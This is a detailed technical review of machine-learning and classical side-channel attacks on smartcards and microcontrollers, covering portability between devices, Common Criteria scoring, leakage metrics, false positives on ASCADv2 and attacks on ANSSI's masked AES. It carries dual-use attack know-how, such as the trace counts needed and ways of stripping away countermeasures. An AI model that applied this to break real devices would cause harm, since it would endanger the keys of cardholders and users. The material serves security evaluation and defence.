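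Changing both the device and the key weakened the attack far more than the two separate changes would suggest. Simpler learning methods, which used only selected points of each trace, had not found the key byte after 100 traces. The experiment was a fairly easy case, because the chip's old manufacturing process produces little variation between copies. The paper cites a template attack on a wireless keyboard whose success rate fell from 100% to 28% on a second keyboard.

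Sixty traces are still very few, so the differences between the training device and the target did not protect this chip. A twentyfold increase would matter more for a protected card. If an attack needed 5,000 traces on the training device, it would need 100,000 on the target at the same ratio, and a card that limits its total number of operations might stop the attack before then.

Training on several copies of a device reduces the loss in performance when the network attacks a different copy. *Mind the Portability* proposes training and checking the network on different copies, so that the attacker notices when the network has learned the quirks of one copy. The paper reports that this improved attacks by an order of magnitude and completely removed the loss. If the copies are on open sale, using several adds little to the attack's Common Criteria rating, because an attack that uses fewer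 than ten copies gets no points for access.

*Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test across two laboratories. Teams in Munich and Zurich measured the electromagnetic emissions of separate STM32F3 microcontrollers running unprotected software AES. Neither team visited the other's laboratory, and the Zurich team arranged its equipment by eye from a photograph. A network trained on one laboratory's traces still detected leakage in the other's, but much less accurately. This result measures how highly the network ranked the correct byte value and does not show that a key was recovered.

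Variety in the training data helped more than quantity. A network trained with the probe in one position detected significant leakage on the other chip in only one position, even though it had about five times as many traces as a network trained with the probe in many positions. An attacker therefore doesn't have to reproduce the original setup exactly, although a close match still helps.

The team also attacked the AES hardware in another microcontroller, the STM32F4. This time, they made all the measurements in Zurich, using two chips and largely separate equipment in two rooms. After training on one chip, the attack failed to recover the full key from 128,000 traces of the other. In a later campaign, it succeeded with about 660,000 traces. Differences between copies of a chip can thus add a lot of work for the attacker, even when the attacker has the same model of chip and the implementation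 has no masking.

Even finding the right device model can be difficult. One of the laboratories at first unknowingly used another variant of the STM32F3, and Bursztein and colleagues confirmed that the two variants differ. Using a sibling product could cause the same problem. But Bursztein and colleagues also cite a 2019 attack on RSA, using a certified arithmetic co-processor, that reportedly transferred well between devices. Portability varies too much between targets for a laboratory to assume that poor portability will protect a product.

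### The smallest training effort that works

An attacker who can get a training device must also keep it long enough to train the attack. In *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, Picek, Heuser and colleagues propose measuring the least training an attack needs to succeed. Evaluators who want a worst case usually assume unlimited profiling instead.

The evaluator first chooses the number of traces from the target, the maximum number H of network settings to try and a threshold for success. The evaluator then collects training traces, tries different settings and adds more traces until an attack reaches the threshold. The result is:

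minimum N such that ρ < δ for at least one of the H settings

N is the number of training traces. In the experiments, ρ is the average position of the correct key byte in the attacker's list of 256 candidates, and δ is 20. An attacker who ranks each correct byte that high can often search for the full key. Chance affects the outcome, so the evaluator should repeat the procedure and average the values of N.

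Picek and colleagues argue that an unlimited attacker is a poor standard for comparing attacks. In theory, such an attacker could break an implementation with a single measurement, and the designer could do nothing to prevent it. A huge training set can also hide an attack's inefficiency. More data may even make an attack worse, because conditions such as temperature drift during a long recording campaign and because a network can overfit to the training device.

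They applied the framework to two public sets of traces from masked AES on an 8-bit microcontroller. On one set, with 40,000 training traces and five candidate networks, the attack needed about 3,100 traces from the target. Trying 50 networks reduced this to about 1,000. On the other set, a network that earlier researchers had carefully tuned reached the threshold with one trace from the target after training on 30,000. More training traces did not improve the result.

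Common Criteria already gives shorter training a lower time score, and the laboratory can work out that score from the framework's N, the number of training traces. If a card performs one operation a second, 20,000 traces take less than six hours and score 1 point, while 200,000 take more than two days and score 2. The difference is small, but the laboratory can also use N to check whether a limit on operations would prevent training. A device that stops working after 10,000 operations cannot supply 20,000 traces, so the attacker would need several copies and have to deal with the differences between them.

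The minimum is only the lowest number this evaluator found, and a better network could lower it. The one-trace result also depends on tuning that other people did beforehand, which the count of settings doesn't include. The training and attack traces in that set used the same key, and *Mind the Portability* found this case much easier to attack than one where both the key and the device change. The framework assumes that the attacker has a training device with a known key, so it can measure how much access an attack needs but can't establish whether outsiders have that access.

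### Attacks that train on the target

A non-profiled learned attack avoids the question of access by training on the target's own traces, with a separate network for each key guess.

Timon introduced this approach in 2019 in *Non-Profiled Deep Learning-based Side-Channel attacks with Sensitivity Analysis*, which adapted deep learning to closed devices. Earlier work had used deep learning only for profiled attacks. Timon tested the method on simulated data, public traces of masked AES, and traces from a board made for side-channel research. It sometimes outperformed correlation analysis on misaligned traces, and it could break masked implementations without information about how the masking worked. Although some of the targets had countermeasures, all were research targets without the access restrictions of a finished bank card.

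Timon accepted that a profiled attack on a closed bank card cannot be carried out, because the card's owner does not control its keys and a transaction counter limits how many traces anyone can collect. This supports ENISA's exception. The counter also hinders Timon's own method, because all the training traces have to come from the target.

Later work made the method more practical. In 2025, Meier and colleagues found that, with modern networks and suitably prepared data, labels that keep only the number of 1s in a byte can work as well as labels that keep the whole byte, and sometimes better. Earlier studies had suggested otherwise. Their AES traces came from a chip with none of the access restrictions of a bank card.

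In 2026 Ledger Donjon applied the method to the official reference implementation of ML-KEM, the new key-agreement standard. The code had no masking, shuffling or timing jitter. The attack recovered secret coefficients, each with 3,329 possible values, from about 400 electromagnetic traces that took a few minutes to collect. The laboratory's earlier correlation attack on a different, optimised version of the algorithm had needed only about 40 traces, so the network offered no obvious benefit on unprotected code.

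The attack's labels were the number of 1s in the predicted value, which is the usual leakage model for correlation analysis, although the article describes the attack as working without a leakage model or a clone device. The laboratory also used a calculation that requires the true secret values to choose which part of the trace to use. An outsider with only the target would have to find that part another way. The experiment therefore shows that the network can pick out the right key, but not that the whole attack works without known secrets.

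In *Weakly Profiling Side-channel Analysis*, Wu, Perin and Picek consider non-profiled attacks more suitable for real-world scenarios but note that such attacks may perform only moderately. Boussam and Calleja Albillos (2025) re-examined a 2021 attack that was reported to recover 100% of the key bits without supervised training. They complain that some deep-learning proposals appeared without thorough analysis of their limits or their advantages over classical statistics.

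Attackers may need even less access in future. *Breaking the Blindfold* (Rezaeezade, Yap and colleagues, 2025) describes a deep-learning attack that needs neither the plaintext nor the ciphertext and that worked on misaligned traces. A laboratory therefore cannot call an attack impractical just because supervised training is impossible. It has to estimate how much effort a non-profiled attack on that product would take, and there is little published evidence about heavily protected cards to guide the estimate.

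### Arguments over the exception

The main argument for the exception is that a rating should describe real attackers. Laboratories receive special samples because their testing time is limited, and real attackers may not have them. ENISA warns evaluators not to underestimate how much the samples helped, because doing so could fail a product unjustly. If a bank card does not let its owner set the keys, limits the number of traces with a counter and has no sibling on sale, an attack might work only after training on an open sample. Failing the card would then penalise its developer for cooperating with the laboratory. Other developers would have a reason to withhold samples, and evaluators would learn less about their products.

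However, ENISA awards points for special samples because attackers might steal them or persuade an insider to hand them over. The exception discards the calculation that accounts for this risk. The developer's assertion concerns what users can do with devices in the field, so it can be true even if a sample later leaks. One leak might be enough for a learned attack, because the thief can train a network on the sample and give copies of the network to people who never see the sample.

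The assertion also describes the market at the time of the evaluation. A new sibling product or a better non-profiled attack could make training possible a year later. Under the scoring rules, a changed assertion leads to a reassessment, but only if the developer notices and reports the change.

The exception is easiest to defend for critical samples, which never leave the developer. Critical samples add 9 points, so many products would reach the High band without the exception. Restricted samples add only 2 points because other companies can get them by signing an agreement, yet the exception raises products with restricted samples to the same High rating. The exception therefore makes the biggest difference where outsiders have the best chance of getting a sample. Limiting it to sensitive and critical samples would correct this, although some products would then fail because of attacks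 that no outsider has had the means to train.

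## What a successful or failed learned attack shows

Even with a suitable training device, a laboratory may train a network that recovers no key. The evaluator then learns something about that network, but perhaps little about the device. Rezaeezade (2026) argues in *Strive to Fail*, a dissertation on learned attacks for evaluators, that an analyst can validly conclude only that "the tested model did not succeed". Trying more networks helps, but nobody can try them all. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a device is secure, and neither does a passed t-test. Evaluators can learn more from a failure if they measure how much information the network extracted.

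### Success rate and guessing entropy

A learned attack ranks the candidates for each part of the key by their scores. The right candidate can come first by luck, so evaluators repeat the attack on different sets of traces from the target. The *success rate* after N traces is the probability that the correct candidate ranks first:

SR(N) = Pr(rank of the correct candidate = 1)

*Guessing entropy* is the average rank of the correct candidate:

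GE(N) = E(rank of the correct candidate)

For a key byte, which has 256 candidates, guessing entropy is 1 when the correct value always ranks first and 128.5 under random guessing. A few bad runs can raise guessing entropy well above 1 even when the success rate is high. If the correct byte ranks first in 90 of 100 runs and 101st in the other ten, the success rate is 90% but the guessing entropy is 11. Rezaeezade averages the rank over 100 runs and counts an attack as successful when guessing entropy reaches 1.

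Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is a poor guide to whether a network can recover the key. A network that always predicts four 1s in a byte can beat random guessing and still reveal nothing about the key. *Perceived Information Revisited II*, by Ito, Ueno and Homma, cites work in which attacks succeeded with networks that had 0% accuracy. This can happen because the attack adds up probabilities over many traces. If a network always ranks the correct value second, it never classifies a trace correctly, but the correct key still gets the highest total because the values predicted by wrong keys usually rank lower.

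Success rate and guessing entropy both depend on the number of traces. After 5,000 traces, a network that needs 20,000 and a network that will never succeed may both look almost useless. The evaluator can tell them apart by measuring how much information each network extracts per trace.

### Information per trace

*Entropy*, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A uniformly random byte Z has an entropy of 8 bits. Someone who sees a trace X may be less uncertain about Z, and H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty that remains. *Mutual information* is the difference:

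MI = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

If a trace revealed the exact number of 1s in the byte and nothing else, the mutual information would be about 2.54 bits. Noise usually makes the real figure much smaller. Mutual information describes the device and the measurements, and CESCA Lab's *What is Perceived Information?* points out that it does not depend on the attacker's capabilities. But calculating it requires the true probability p(Z | X) of each value given each trace, which nobody knows for a real chip.

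The evaluator does have the network's own probabilities, q(Z | X). *Cross-entropy* is the expected value of −log₂ q(Z | X), which is the quantity that training tries to make small. Subtracting it from the entropy gives *perceived information*, a metric that dates from 2011:

PI = H(Z) − E[−log₂ q(Z | X)]

A network that gives every byte value a probability of 1/256 has a cross-entropy of 8 bits and a perceived information of zero. A network whose probabilities were exactly right would reach the mutual information. No network can exceed it, because the gap between the two is:

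MI − PI = E[D(p ‖ q)] ≥ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so perceived information is a lower bound on the true leakage. Masure, Dumas and Prouff proved in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) that, with enough traces, the usual way of training a network amounts to maximising this bound.

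The bound holds in expectation on fresh traces, but it can fail on the training traces because memorised noise can inflate the result. The average over fresh traces still fluctuates. If −log₂ q has a standard deviation of 0.25 bits across traces, an average over 10,000 traces has a standard error of 0.0025 bits.

Suppose a network attacks a uniform secret byte with a cross-entropy of 7.98 bits on fresh traces. Its perceived information is 8 − 7.98 = 0.02 bits per trace. Identifying the byte takes 8 bits, so the attack should need roughly 8 / 0.02 = 400 traces. If the true leakage is 0.2 bits per trace, a better network might need only about 40. An evaluator who relied on the first network would then overestimate the number of traces an attacker needs by a factor of ten.

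The division by 0.2 follows from a theorem that Ito and colleagues take from earlier work. To find a uniform byte with success rate r, any attack needs at least this many traces:

N ≥ [8 − H₂(r) − (1 − r) log₂ 255] / MI

H₂(r) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability r. The numerator is 8 for certain success, which gives 40 traces in the example, and about 6.7 for a 90% success rate, which gives 34. These are minimums for every possible attack. The figure of 400 is not a guaranteed minimum, because it uses the perceived information of one network in place of the unknown mutual information. Masure, Dumas and Prouff caution that the theorem becomes less precise for attacks that need many traces, so 400 is best read as an order of magnitude.

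### Zero and negative values

An attack may work even when perceived information is negative. Suppose two networks predict the same secret bit from a series of traces. Both are right 60% of the time and make the same mistakes. One always assigns a probability of 60% to its answer, so its cross-entropy is 0.971 bits and its perceived information is 0.029 bits. The other always assigns 99%. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it rises to 2.67 bits and perceived information falls to −1.67 bits. Both networks favour the same value in every trace, so the attack chooses the same value with either network. After 100 traces, that value is correct about 97% of the time.

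Ito and colleagues show that, in general, multiplying a network's raw outputs by a positive constant changes its confidence and can increase its cross-entropy without limit, but does not change how it ranks the keys. This disproved a conjecture by Masure, Dumas and Prouff that perceived information limits the success rate of a given network. One correction is to choose the constant that gives the lowest cross-entropy and then calculate perceived information. Ito and colleagues call the result *effective perceived information*. For the overconfident network in the example, this correction raises the value from −1.67 to 0.029.

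They also proved a limit that does hold, based on the mutual information between the network's outputs and the secret value, which they call *latent perceived information*. This quantity is hard to calculate directly, but they identified conditions under which the corrected, or effective, version can replace it. Their experiments on masked AES in software and hardware supported the substitution. An evaluator can therefore use the effective version to judge how well this particular network could do.

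A corrected value of zero still doesn't show that the device leaks nothing. In the earlier example of a secret bit split into three shares, any two shares together reveal nothing about the bit. A network that used only two of them would have a perceived information of at most zero, however many traces it had, even if all three shares leaked clearly.

Masure, Dumas and Prouff divide the shortfall into three errors. The chosen family of networks may not include one that describes the device well, the training set may be too small, or the training may fail to find the best network in the family. All three are limits of the evaluator's method. Masking and other countermeasures may make them larger, but the evaluator can't tell from the low value alone how much of it is due to the device's protection and how much to a poor model.

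*Information Bounds and Convergence Rates for Side-Channel Security Evaluators*, by Masure, Cassiers and colleagues (2023), shows how to estimate the effect of a small training set. The evaluator calculates the information twice, once on fresh traces and once on the training traces. If training found the best fit, the most this family of models could learn from unlimited data lies, on average, between the two results.

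Suppose a model's perceived information is 0.02 bits per trace on fresh traces and 0.05 on the training traces. More training data could then raise the fresh-trace figure to about 0.05 at most, which would reduce the estimated number of traces needed for the attack from 400 to 160. If the two figures were almost equal, the evaluator could stop collecting training traces. But the device might still leak 0.2 bits per trace, because the 0.05 limit applies only to this family of models, and a network with a different design could extract more.

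The same work gives a rough idea of how much data an evaluator needs. For ordinary neural networks, the guaranteed bound on error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of training traces, so halving it takes four times as many traces. If the family of models contains one that matches the device perfectly, twice as many are enough. Masure, Cassiers and their co-authors found that these rates depend on the model and not on how the device leaks, so they are useful for planning. They also showed that an older proposed upper limit, which measures a model against its own predictions, can fail for the kind of leakage that masking produces.

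### How much depends on the network

Rezaeezade generated 500 networks of each of two common types, fully connected and convolutional, with random settings, and used them to attack public ASCAD traces of masked AES. Each attack could use up to 5,000 traces from the target. Of the fully connected networks, which are simpler, 172 reached a guessing entropy of 1, compared with 70 of the convolutional networks. Many of the other convolutional networks did no better than guessing. But the five best convolutional networks needed about 50 traces on average, while the five best fully connected ones needed about 550.

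These figures show that a short search can mislead. An evaluator who picked ten convolutional networks at random in the same way would have had a 22% chance of seeing all ten fail, even though the best networks broke the target with about 50 traces.

More training data doesn't always help. Rezaeezade retrained successful networks on larger sets, starting from the same initial weights each time. The table lists three of these networks and the number of traces each needed from the target. "Failed" means that 5,000 traces were not enough.

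| Target and network | 50,000 training traces | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked software, network A | 4,435 | 1,712 | 899 | 745 |
| Masked software, network B | 2,419 | Failed | 520 | 631 |
| Unprotected hardware, network C | 3,401 | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Network A is the more typical case on the masked software, where 25 of the 27 networks in its group needed fewer target traces after training on 200,000 traces than after 50,000. But an evaluator who happened to train network B on 100,000 traces would have reported a failure. Results were worse on the hardware target, which had no countermeasures but noisier traces. Twenty networks succeeded there after training on 50,000 traces, but half of them failed with the largest training set.

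Rezaeezade attributes such failures more to unsuitable settings than to the amount of data. One network that failed after training on 100,000 traces succeeded when trained for half or twice as long. Standard remedies for overfitting improved the average result, but one of them made about 30% of the networks worse. Rezaeezade also warns that small changes in the random initial weights can lead to very different outcomes. An evaluator who trains each network only once therefore can't tell whether a failure came from an unsuitable network or unlucky initial weights.

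Combining several networks reduces this dependence on luck. Rezaeezade selected the best five of 50 random networks and added up their scores to attack a masked implementation of Ascon, a cipher that NIST chose as a standard for small devices. The combination recovered the targeted key bytes with fewer than 3,000 traces. An evaluator relying on earlier attacks, which had achieved little, would have thought the implementation much stronger than it was.

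Rezaeezade recommends that after a failed attack, the evaluator conclude only that they detected no exploitable leakage with the best attacks the budget realistically allowed. The strength of that conclusion depends on how extensive the search was, and limited testing time may keep it short. A useful report would therefore state how many networks the laboratory trained, how often it restarted them, how many traces it used and how much information the best network extracted.

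The laboratory can also check its method on a weaker version of the same product, for example with one countermeasure switched off. If the networks fail there too, their failure on the full product is weak evidence of security. If they succeed easily on the weaker version and fail completely on the full one, the countermeasure is probably part of the reason.

### A recovered key without any leakage

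An attack can also appear to succeed even when the network has learned nothing from the device's leakage. In *Is it Really Broken?*, Rousselot, Heydemann and colleagues (2026) re-examined a recent attack on ASCADv2 that its authors had presented as the state of the art. ASCADv2 is a public set of traces from an AES implementation by ANSSI. According to data.gouv.fr, it contains 800,000 processed traces, and the implementation combines shuffling with affine masking, which multiplies each secret value by one random number and adds another.

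Rousselot and colleagues proved that the network had learned no leakage, even though the attack had passed the usual checks and its guessing entropy fell as it should. The network had instead learned how often each intermediate value occurred in the data. Some values were more frequent than others, and the usual scoring formula turned these frequencies into evidence for the correct key.

As a simplified example, suppose a chip computes a bit that depends on the key, and this bit happens to be 0 in 60% of the recorded runs. A network can learn to ignore the traces and always assign a probability of 60% to 0 and 40% to 1. When the attacker tries the correct key, the calculated bits are also 0 in 60% of runs, and the average score is −0.971 per trace. If the calculated bits for every wrong key are half 0s and half 1s, the average score for those keys is −1.029. After 1,000 traces, the correct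 key leads by about 58 bits and ranks first almost every time, even if the chip leaks nothing.

The same error can go unnoticed in perceived information. An evaluator who assumes that the bit is uniform will subtract 0.971 from 1 and get 0.029 bits per trace, the same as for the well-calibrated network that was right 60% of the time. But a bit that is 0 in 60% of cases has an entropy of only 0.971 bits, so the correct result is zero. Similarly, starting from 8 bits for a byte is valid only if all 256 values are equally common.

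Rousselot and colleagues propose that evaluators check for significant biases in the distribution of the target value before training, then examine the trained network for signs that it relies on them. They also give guidelines for avoiding conditions in which guessing entropy is unreliable, and derive a new scoring rule, the Asymptotically Optimal Distinguisher, which provably removes the influence of frequencies the network has learned. In the example, dividing each of the network's probabilities by the overall frequency of that value removes this influence. The result is always 1, so every key gets the same score and the apparent success disappears.

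They tested the method on the ASCADv2 attack, which it correctly identified as a false positive, and on versions of the older ASCADv1 data to which they had added biases. These tests show that the method can expose this type of error, but not how many other published attacks contain it.

Another simple control for a suspicious success is to shuffle the target's traces, so that each one is paired with the input from a different run, and repeat the attack. A real attack should fail, because the traces no longer match the inputs. In the example, the correct key would still rank first, showing that the traces had contributed nothing.

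Using the same key for training and attack creates a similar risk. With a fixed key, each plaintext byte value always produces the same intermediate value. A network could therefore infer the public plaintext from the traces and learn which intermediate value goes with it. It would then seem to recover the key from new traces with the same key without using any secret leakage, but would still return the training key when given traces with a different one. One widely used version of ASCAD has a single key throughout, while the CHES 2018 contest data used different keys for training and attack.

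A flaw in widely shared traces, such as those of ASCAD, can affect many studies. *A Second Look at the ASCAD Databases* (Egger et al., 2022) noted that a vast amount of work used these traces but only a few papers examined the traces themselves. The official page for ASCADv2 warns that five of the training traces contain only zeros and could bias an evaluation. These are easy to miss among several hundred thousand traces, though five seem too few to explain the false positive.

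Refuting one attack also doesn't make the target secure. In 2023, Wu, Perin and Picek reported a different attack that recovered the ASCADv2 keys in less than a minute by exploiting weaknesses in the affine masking.

### Finding the cause of a leak

When a network recovers a key from real leakage, the developer needs to know what to fix, but the key alone doesn't show which instruction leaked or how the network combined the shares. Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) point out in *It's Not Just a Phase* that the evaluator can then give no feedback beyond pass or fail, which makes a cost-effective fix harder to find. Their work later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*.

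Karayalçin and his co-authors used *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out from a network's internal values what procedure it follows. They trained networks on three public sets of traces from masked AES, including traces from the CHES 2018 contest, without supplying the masks. Networks that attack masked implementations often make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. The researchers tracked perceived information to find these jumps, then examined what had changed in the network each time.

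On the contest traces, the network improved in two jumps. After the first, it could distinguish secret bytes with many 1s from those with few. After the second, it could also distinguish bytes with an even number of 1s from those with an odd number. The second ability suggests how the network combined the shares. The exclusive-or of two shares contains an even number of 1s if both shares have an even number or both have an odd number, and an odd number otherwise. The network could therefore use the number of 1s in each share to compute whether the secret had an even or odd number.

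The network's internal values supported this explanation. When the researchers plotted them, the traces formed a grid, with one direction for each share. When they fixed the internal value for one share, the network's output changed with the other share. This let them estimate the shares in individual traces and calculate when each one leaked. On the contest target, one set of spikes marked the moment when the chip loaded the mask. A developer can then examine the instructions that run at that moment.

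The method assumes that the attack has succeeded and that the evaluator knows the recovered part of the key. If the network ranks the wrong key first, Karayalçin and colleagues expect the analysis to offer little insight, so it can't explain most failures. An analyst also has to recognise the patterns, and the ASCAD traces, which leaked mainly through the lowest bits of each byte, needed extra analysis. The evidence comes from three research targets, though the published abstract concludes that the approach can scale to realistic settings. The method is most useful when a laboratory doesn't know the masks, because a laboratory that does can locate their leakage with ordinary statistics.

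Other methods aim only to find the moments in a trace that matter for recovering the key. In *OccPoIs*, Yap, Bhasin and Picek use occlusion, hiding parts of a trace and checking whether the network can still recover the key. Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy (2024) work from the defender's side in *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks*, using competing training objectives to identify the moments that leak a key. *I know what your layers did* instead examines the inside of the network, using perceived information to find which layers process the secret shares and whether they combine them.

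A map of the points a network uses can miss some of the chip's leaks. If a chip leaks the same share at two moments, the network may rely on only one of them, and hiding the other will have no effect on the attack. A developer who fixes the first leak could find that a newly trained network recovers the key from the second. After each fix, the laboratory has to record new traces and train again.

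## Evaluation from the worst-case attacker

A laboratory that tries one network after another can't tell how far its attacks still are from the best possible one. Azouaoui and colleagues propose a *backwards evaluation*, which starts with a *worst-case attacker* who has full design knowledge and almost unlimited profiling. The evaluator looks for the strongest attack this attacker could carry out, then removes the advantages one at a time and works out how much harder the attack becomes.

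During profiling, the worst-case attacker has the source code or hardware description, chooses the inputs and keys, knows the random masks, and can switch off countermeasures if the device allows it. During the attack, the key and masks are secret. This attacker is easier to define than the best practical one because the definition doesn't depend on what people currently find practical.

Knowing the masks makes profiling much simpler. If a chip splits a byte into three shares, 65,536 combinations of shares give the same secret value, and each combination leaks differently. An evaluator without the masks has to model this whole mixture, while one who knows them can model each share separately, using only 256 templates per share.

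### Which steps carry guarantees

Azouaoui and colleagues divide an evaluation into steps and informally rate how close the known methods come to the best possible result. The table gives their ratings for a worst-case attacker.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Records traces and reduces noise | Heuristic, moderate risk |
| Detection and mapping | Finds leaks and links them to operations | Well understood |
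| Modelling | Describes how each value leaks | Main remaining risk |
| Information extraction | Applies the model to new traces | Well understood |
| Simple processing | Recovers the key piece by piece | Close to optimal |
| Advanced processing | Solves for the whole key at once | Heuristic, moderate risk |

Evaluators have no theory for building the best measurement setup. A poor setup adds noise, and masking amplifies the effect of noise exponentially, so the laboratory overestimates security most for masked products. Azouaoui and colleagues recommend comparing setups on standard boards and allowing a safety margin.

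Modelling the leakage is difficult even when the evaluator has the source code and the masks. The best model depends on the lowest statistical moment that reveals the key, and finding that moment becomes harder as the number of shares grows. Neural networks need fewer assumptions, but in the work available in 2020 they needed more training data. Once the model is accurate, the remaining steps are easier. Adding up log-probabilities is the optimal way to combine traces, and known algorithms closely estimate how many full keys an attacker would still have to try. Methods that solve for the whole key at once are harder to tune, although experiments suggest that evaluators lose little by tuning them imperfectly.

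These ratings get worse when the evaluator lacks the worst-case attacker's advantages. An evaluator who doesn't know the masks may have to search for combinations of points that leak together, and there is no optimal method for doing so. Azouaoui and colleagues conclude that an evaluator can argue for optimality only in the worst-case setting. They also criticise the confidential list of attacks used under Common Criteria, because nobody has given scientific grounds for what it includes. They add that the strongest attack on a product may combine methods that are not on the list.

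### The French AES implementation

In 2019 ANSSI published the code of a protected AES for low-cost ARM processors. It was a research and teaching example, with no claim that it would pass certification. Besides shuffling, the code uses affine masking, which turns each byte x into

c = (α ⊗ x) ⊕ β

where α and β are random masks, α is normally not zero, and ⊗ is multiplication in the byte arithmetic that AES uses. ANSSI's preliminary assessment detected no dependence on the data with up to 100,000 measurements.

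In *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, Bronchain and Standaert (2019) used classical Gaussian templates and needed fewer than 2,000 measurements to narrow the key to under 2³² candidates. They had one copy of the chip, measuring equipment worth a few thousand euros and the public source code, and they knew the key and masks during profiling.

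Countermeasures normally multiply each other's effect, but Bronchain and Standaert used their knowledge of the code to attack each one separately, an approach they call *dissection*. *Worst-case side-channel security* (Bronchain, 2022) reports that the attack identified α from a single trace, with no errors in 200,000 traces. In one step of the cipher, the shuffling had only four possible orders, and the attack identified the right one 98% of the time. This left only two-share masking, on a chip with little noise.

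The best classical version of the attack needed about 1,100 traces. Without using what the traces revealed about the order, it needed about 20,000. This increase is roughly the factor of 16 that theory predicts, since four possible orders cut the information about each share by a factor of four, and with two shares the number of traces grows by a factor of 4². On ANSSI's own measurements, the attack needed about 5,000 traces, so an unusually good measuring setup doesn't explain its success.

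Azouaoui and colleagues also consider an attacker with fewer advantages. An attacker without the code would probably be unable to target the countermeasures separately, and profiling takes much more effort when the masks are unknown. They put the gap between the worst-case attack and the simple attack in ANSSI's assessment at more than a factor of 50.

Keeping the source code secret would protect one elliptic-curve implementation much less than it would have protected the masked AES. The implementation had no countermeasures and also ran on an ARM processor. A worst-case attack on it combined up to 1,600 intermediate values from a single trace. An attacker without the source code could guess how the routines in such an implementation usually work. Identifying the multiplication routine would give access to about 46% of the key-dependent leakage, and identifying the modular reduction routine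 would add more than 50%.

### Learned attacks on the same target

In 2020 Azouaoui and colleagues wrote that black-box approaches, such as those based on machine learning, seemed unable to identify ANSSI's countermeasures efficiently. Bronchain had given a neural network the same trace points as the classical attack, but not the masks, and the network never recovered the key.

Bronchain ran simulations to find out why. Against ordinary two-share masking, a network trained without access to the mask values did as well as templates built with them. Against ANSSI's type of masking, the network did worse even when it received the value of α. With 4-bit values, it needed five times as many traces as for ordinary masking, and with 8-bit values, a hundred times as many were not enough. The network had to learn the multiplication by α from examples, whereas an analyst can calculate it. Bronchain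 acknowledged that these experiments did not prove that other networks would fail.

Bronchain reduced the number of traces needed for the dissection attack from 1,100 to 900 by using a neural network for the narrower task of reading the individual shares.

Later learned attacks were much stronger. Masure and Strullu (2021), in *Side Channel Analysis against the ANSSI’s protected AES implementation on ARM*, released the ASCADv2 traces with their own learned attacks. Marquet and Oswald, in *A Comparison of Multi-task learning and Single-task learning Approaches*, report that the best of these attacks needed 60 traces, with the masks known during training. NCC Group, a security consultancy, followed the same approach on the public data and recovered a key from about 40 to 100 traces in a simplified setting.

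Attacks without known masks took longer to appear. Marquet and Oswald (2023), in *Exploring multi-task learning in the context of masked AES implementations*, reported the first networks to defeat all the masks in ASCADv2 without access to them during training. Rousselot and colleagues showed that at least one published attack on these traces was a false positive, so such results need careful checking.

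Classical methods also succeeded without knowledge of the masks. The attack by Wu, Perin and Picek in *Not so Difficult in the End* works because all the bytes in one encryption share the same masks when they pass through the S-box. But they disabled the shuffling, and they estimate that overcoming it would take about 120 times as many traces. They also cite an attack that needed no training device but used 100 million traces.

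Deep learning therefore achieved more on this target than the 2020 assessment suggested. But the 60-trace attack depended on known masks, as did the earlier classical attack, which had already shown that the implementation was weak.

The older ASCAD traces, from an AES implementation with two-share masking, also show how much knowing the masks helps an attacker. With known masks and 5,000 training traces, Bronchain's classical attack needed only one trace from the target to make the search for the 14 masked key bytes trivial. Training and attack together took less than four minutes on a laptop. Marquet and Oswald cite a learned attack that also needed only one trace, without knowing the masks. In Bronchain's simulations of correctly masked devices, every profiled method he tested eventually extracted the same amount of information whether or not the masks were known. Knowing them mainly reduced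 the amount of training data needed.

If this holds more widely, a worst-case evaluation can also indicate how far attacks without special access might improve during a product's life, as researchers find better networks and attackers collect more data. ANSSI's code fits this pattern, since the worst-case attack appeared about four years before Marquet and Oswald reported defeating the masks without access to them.

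### Open and closed designs

Bronchain and Standaert see the case mainly as an argument against closed-source evaluation. In their 2020 slides of the same title, an open evaluation gives the evaluator complete knowledge and control of the target, and a closed one restricts both. They argue that closed evaluation makes it harder to check the physical assumptions behind a countermeasure. It also conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that everything about a cryptographic system except the key should be public.

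Standaert and colleagues say that certification practices, including those of Common Criteria, partly encourage the closed approach. The scoring rules give developers a reason to keep designs secret, because an attack that requires closely guarded design information can earn up to nine points for it. They trace this approach to the years after differential power analysis appeared, when industry urgently needed protection and had no good formal solutions. Companies combined countermeasures with some secrecy, and certification schemes developed to judge the practical security of the result.

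Bronchain concludes that ANSSI was right to publish its code. Secrecy would have delayed the attack by the time needed to reverse-engineer one implementation, but the chip would have leaked just as much. A closed evaluation could also have given users a false sense of security.

The case is strong evidence that simple tests can miss a serious weakness, and that finding it doesn't require deep learning. It is weaker evidence about certified products, because ANSSI's assessment was only preliminary. A Common Criteria laboratory would normally go much further, with access to design documents and possibly special samples.

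Deep learning still matters under this diagnosis because it can reduce the protection that secrecy provides. As networks get better at defeating unknown masks, a developer gains less by keeping the masks secret.

### What masking proofs guarantee

Even a worst-case attack shows only what one evaluator managed to do. In *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations*, Masure contrasts industry's practice of grading a product by the attacks known when it is deployed with provable bounds that also hold against later attacks. Such bounds exist for masking under certain conditions.

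Designers usually begin with the *probing model*, in which an attacker can read the exact values on any d − 1 wires of a circuit that splits each secret into d shares. They prove that these values reveal nothing about the secret, first for small components and then for the whole circuit. Other theorems extend the result to a more realistic attacker, who sees a noisy version of every share. Leaving out details, the number of traces that any attack needs is at least about

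N ≈ c / Iᵈ

where I is the mutual information between a trace and one share, and c depends on the size of the secret and the desired success rate.

If c is 1 and each share leaks 0.01 bits per trace, an attack needs about 10,000 traces against two shares and 100 million against four. If each share leaks 0.5 bits instead, it needs only 4 and 16 traces, respectively.

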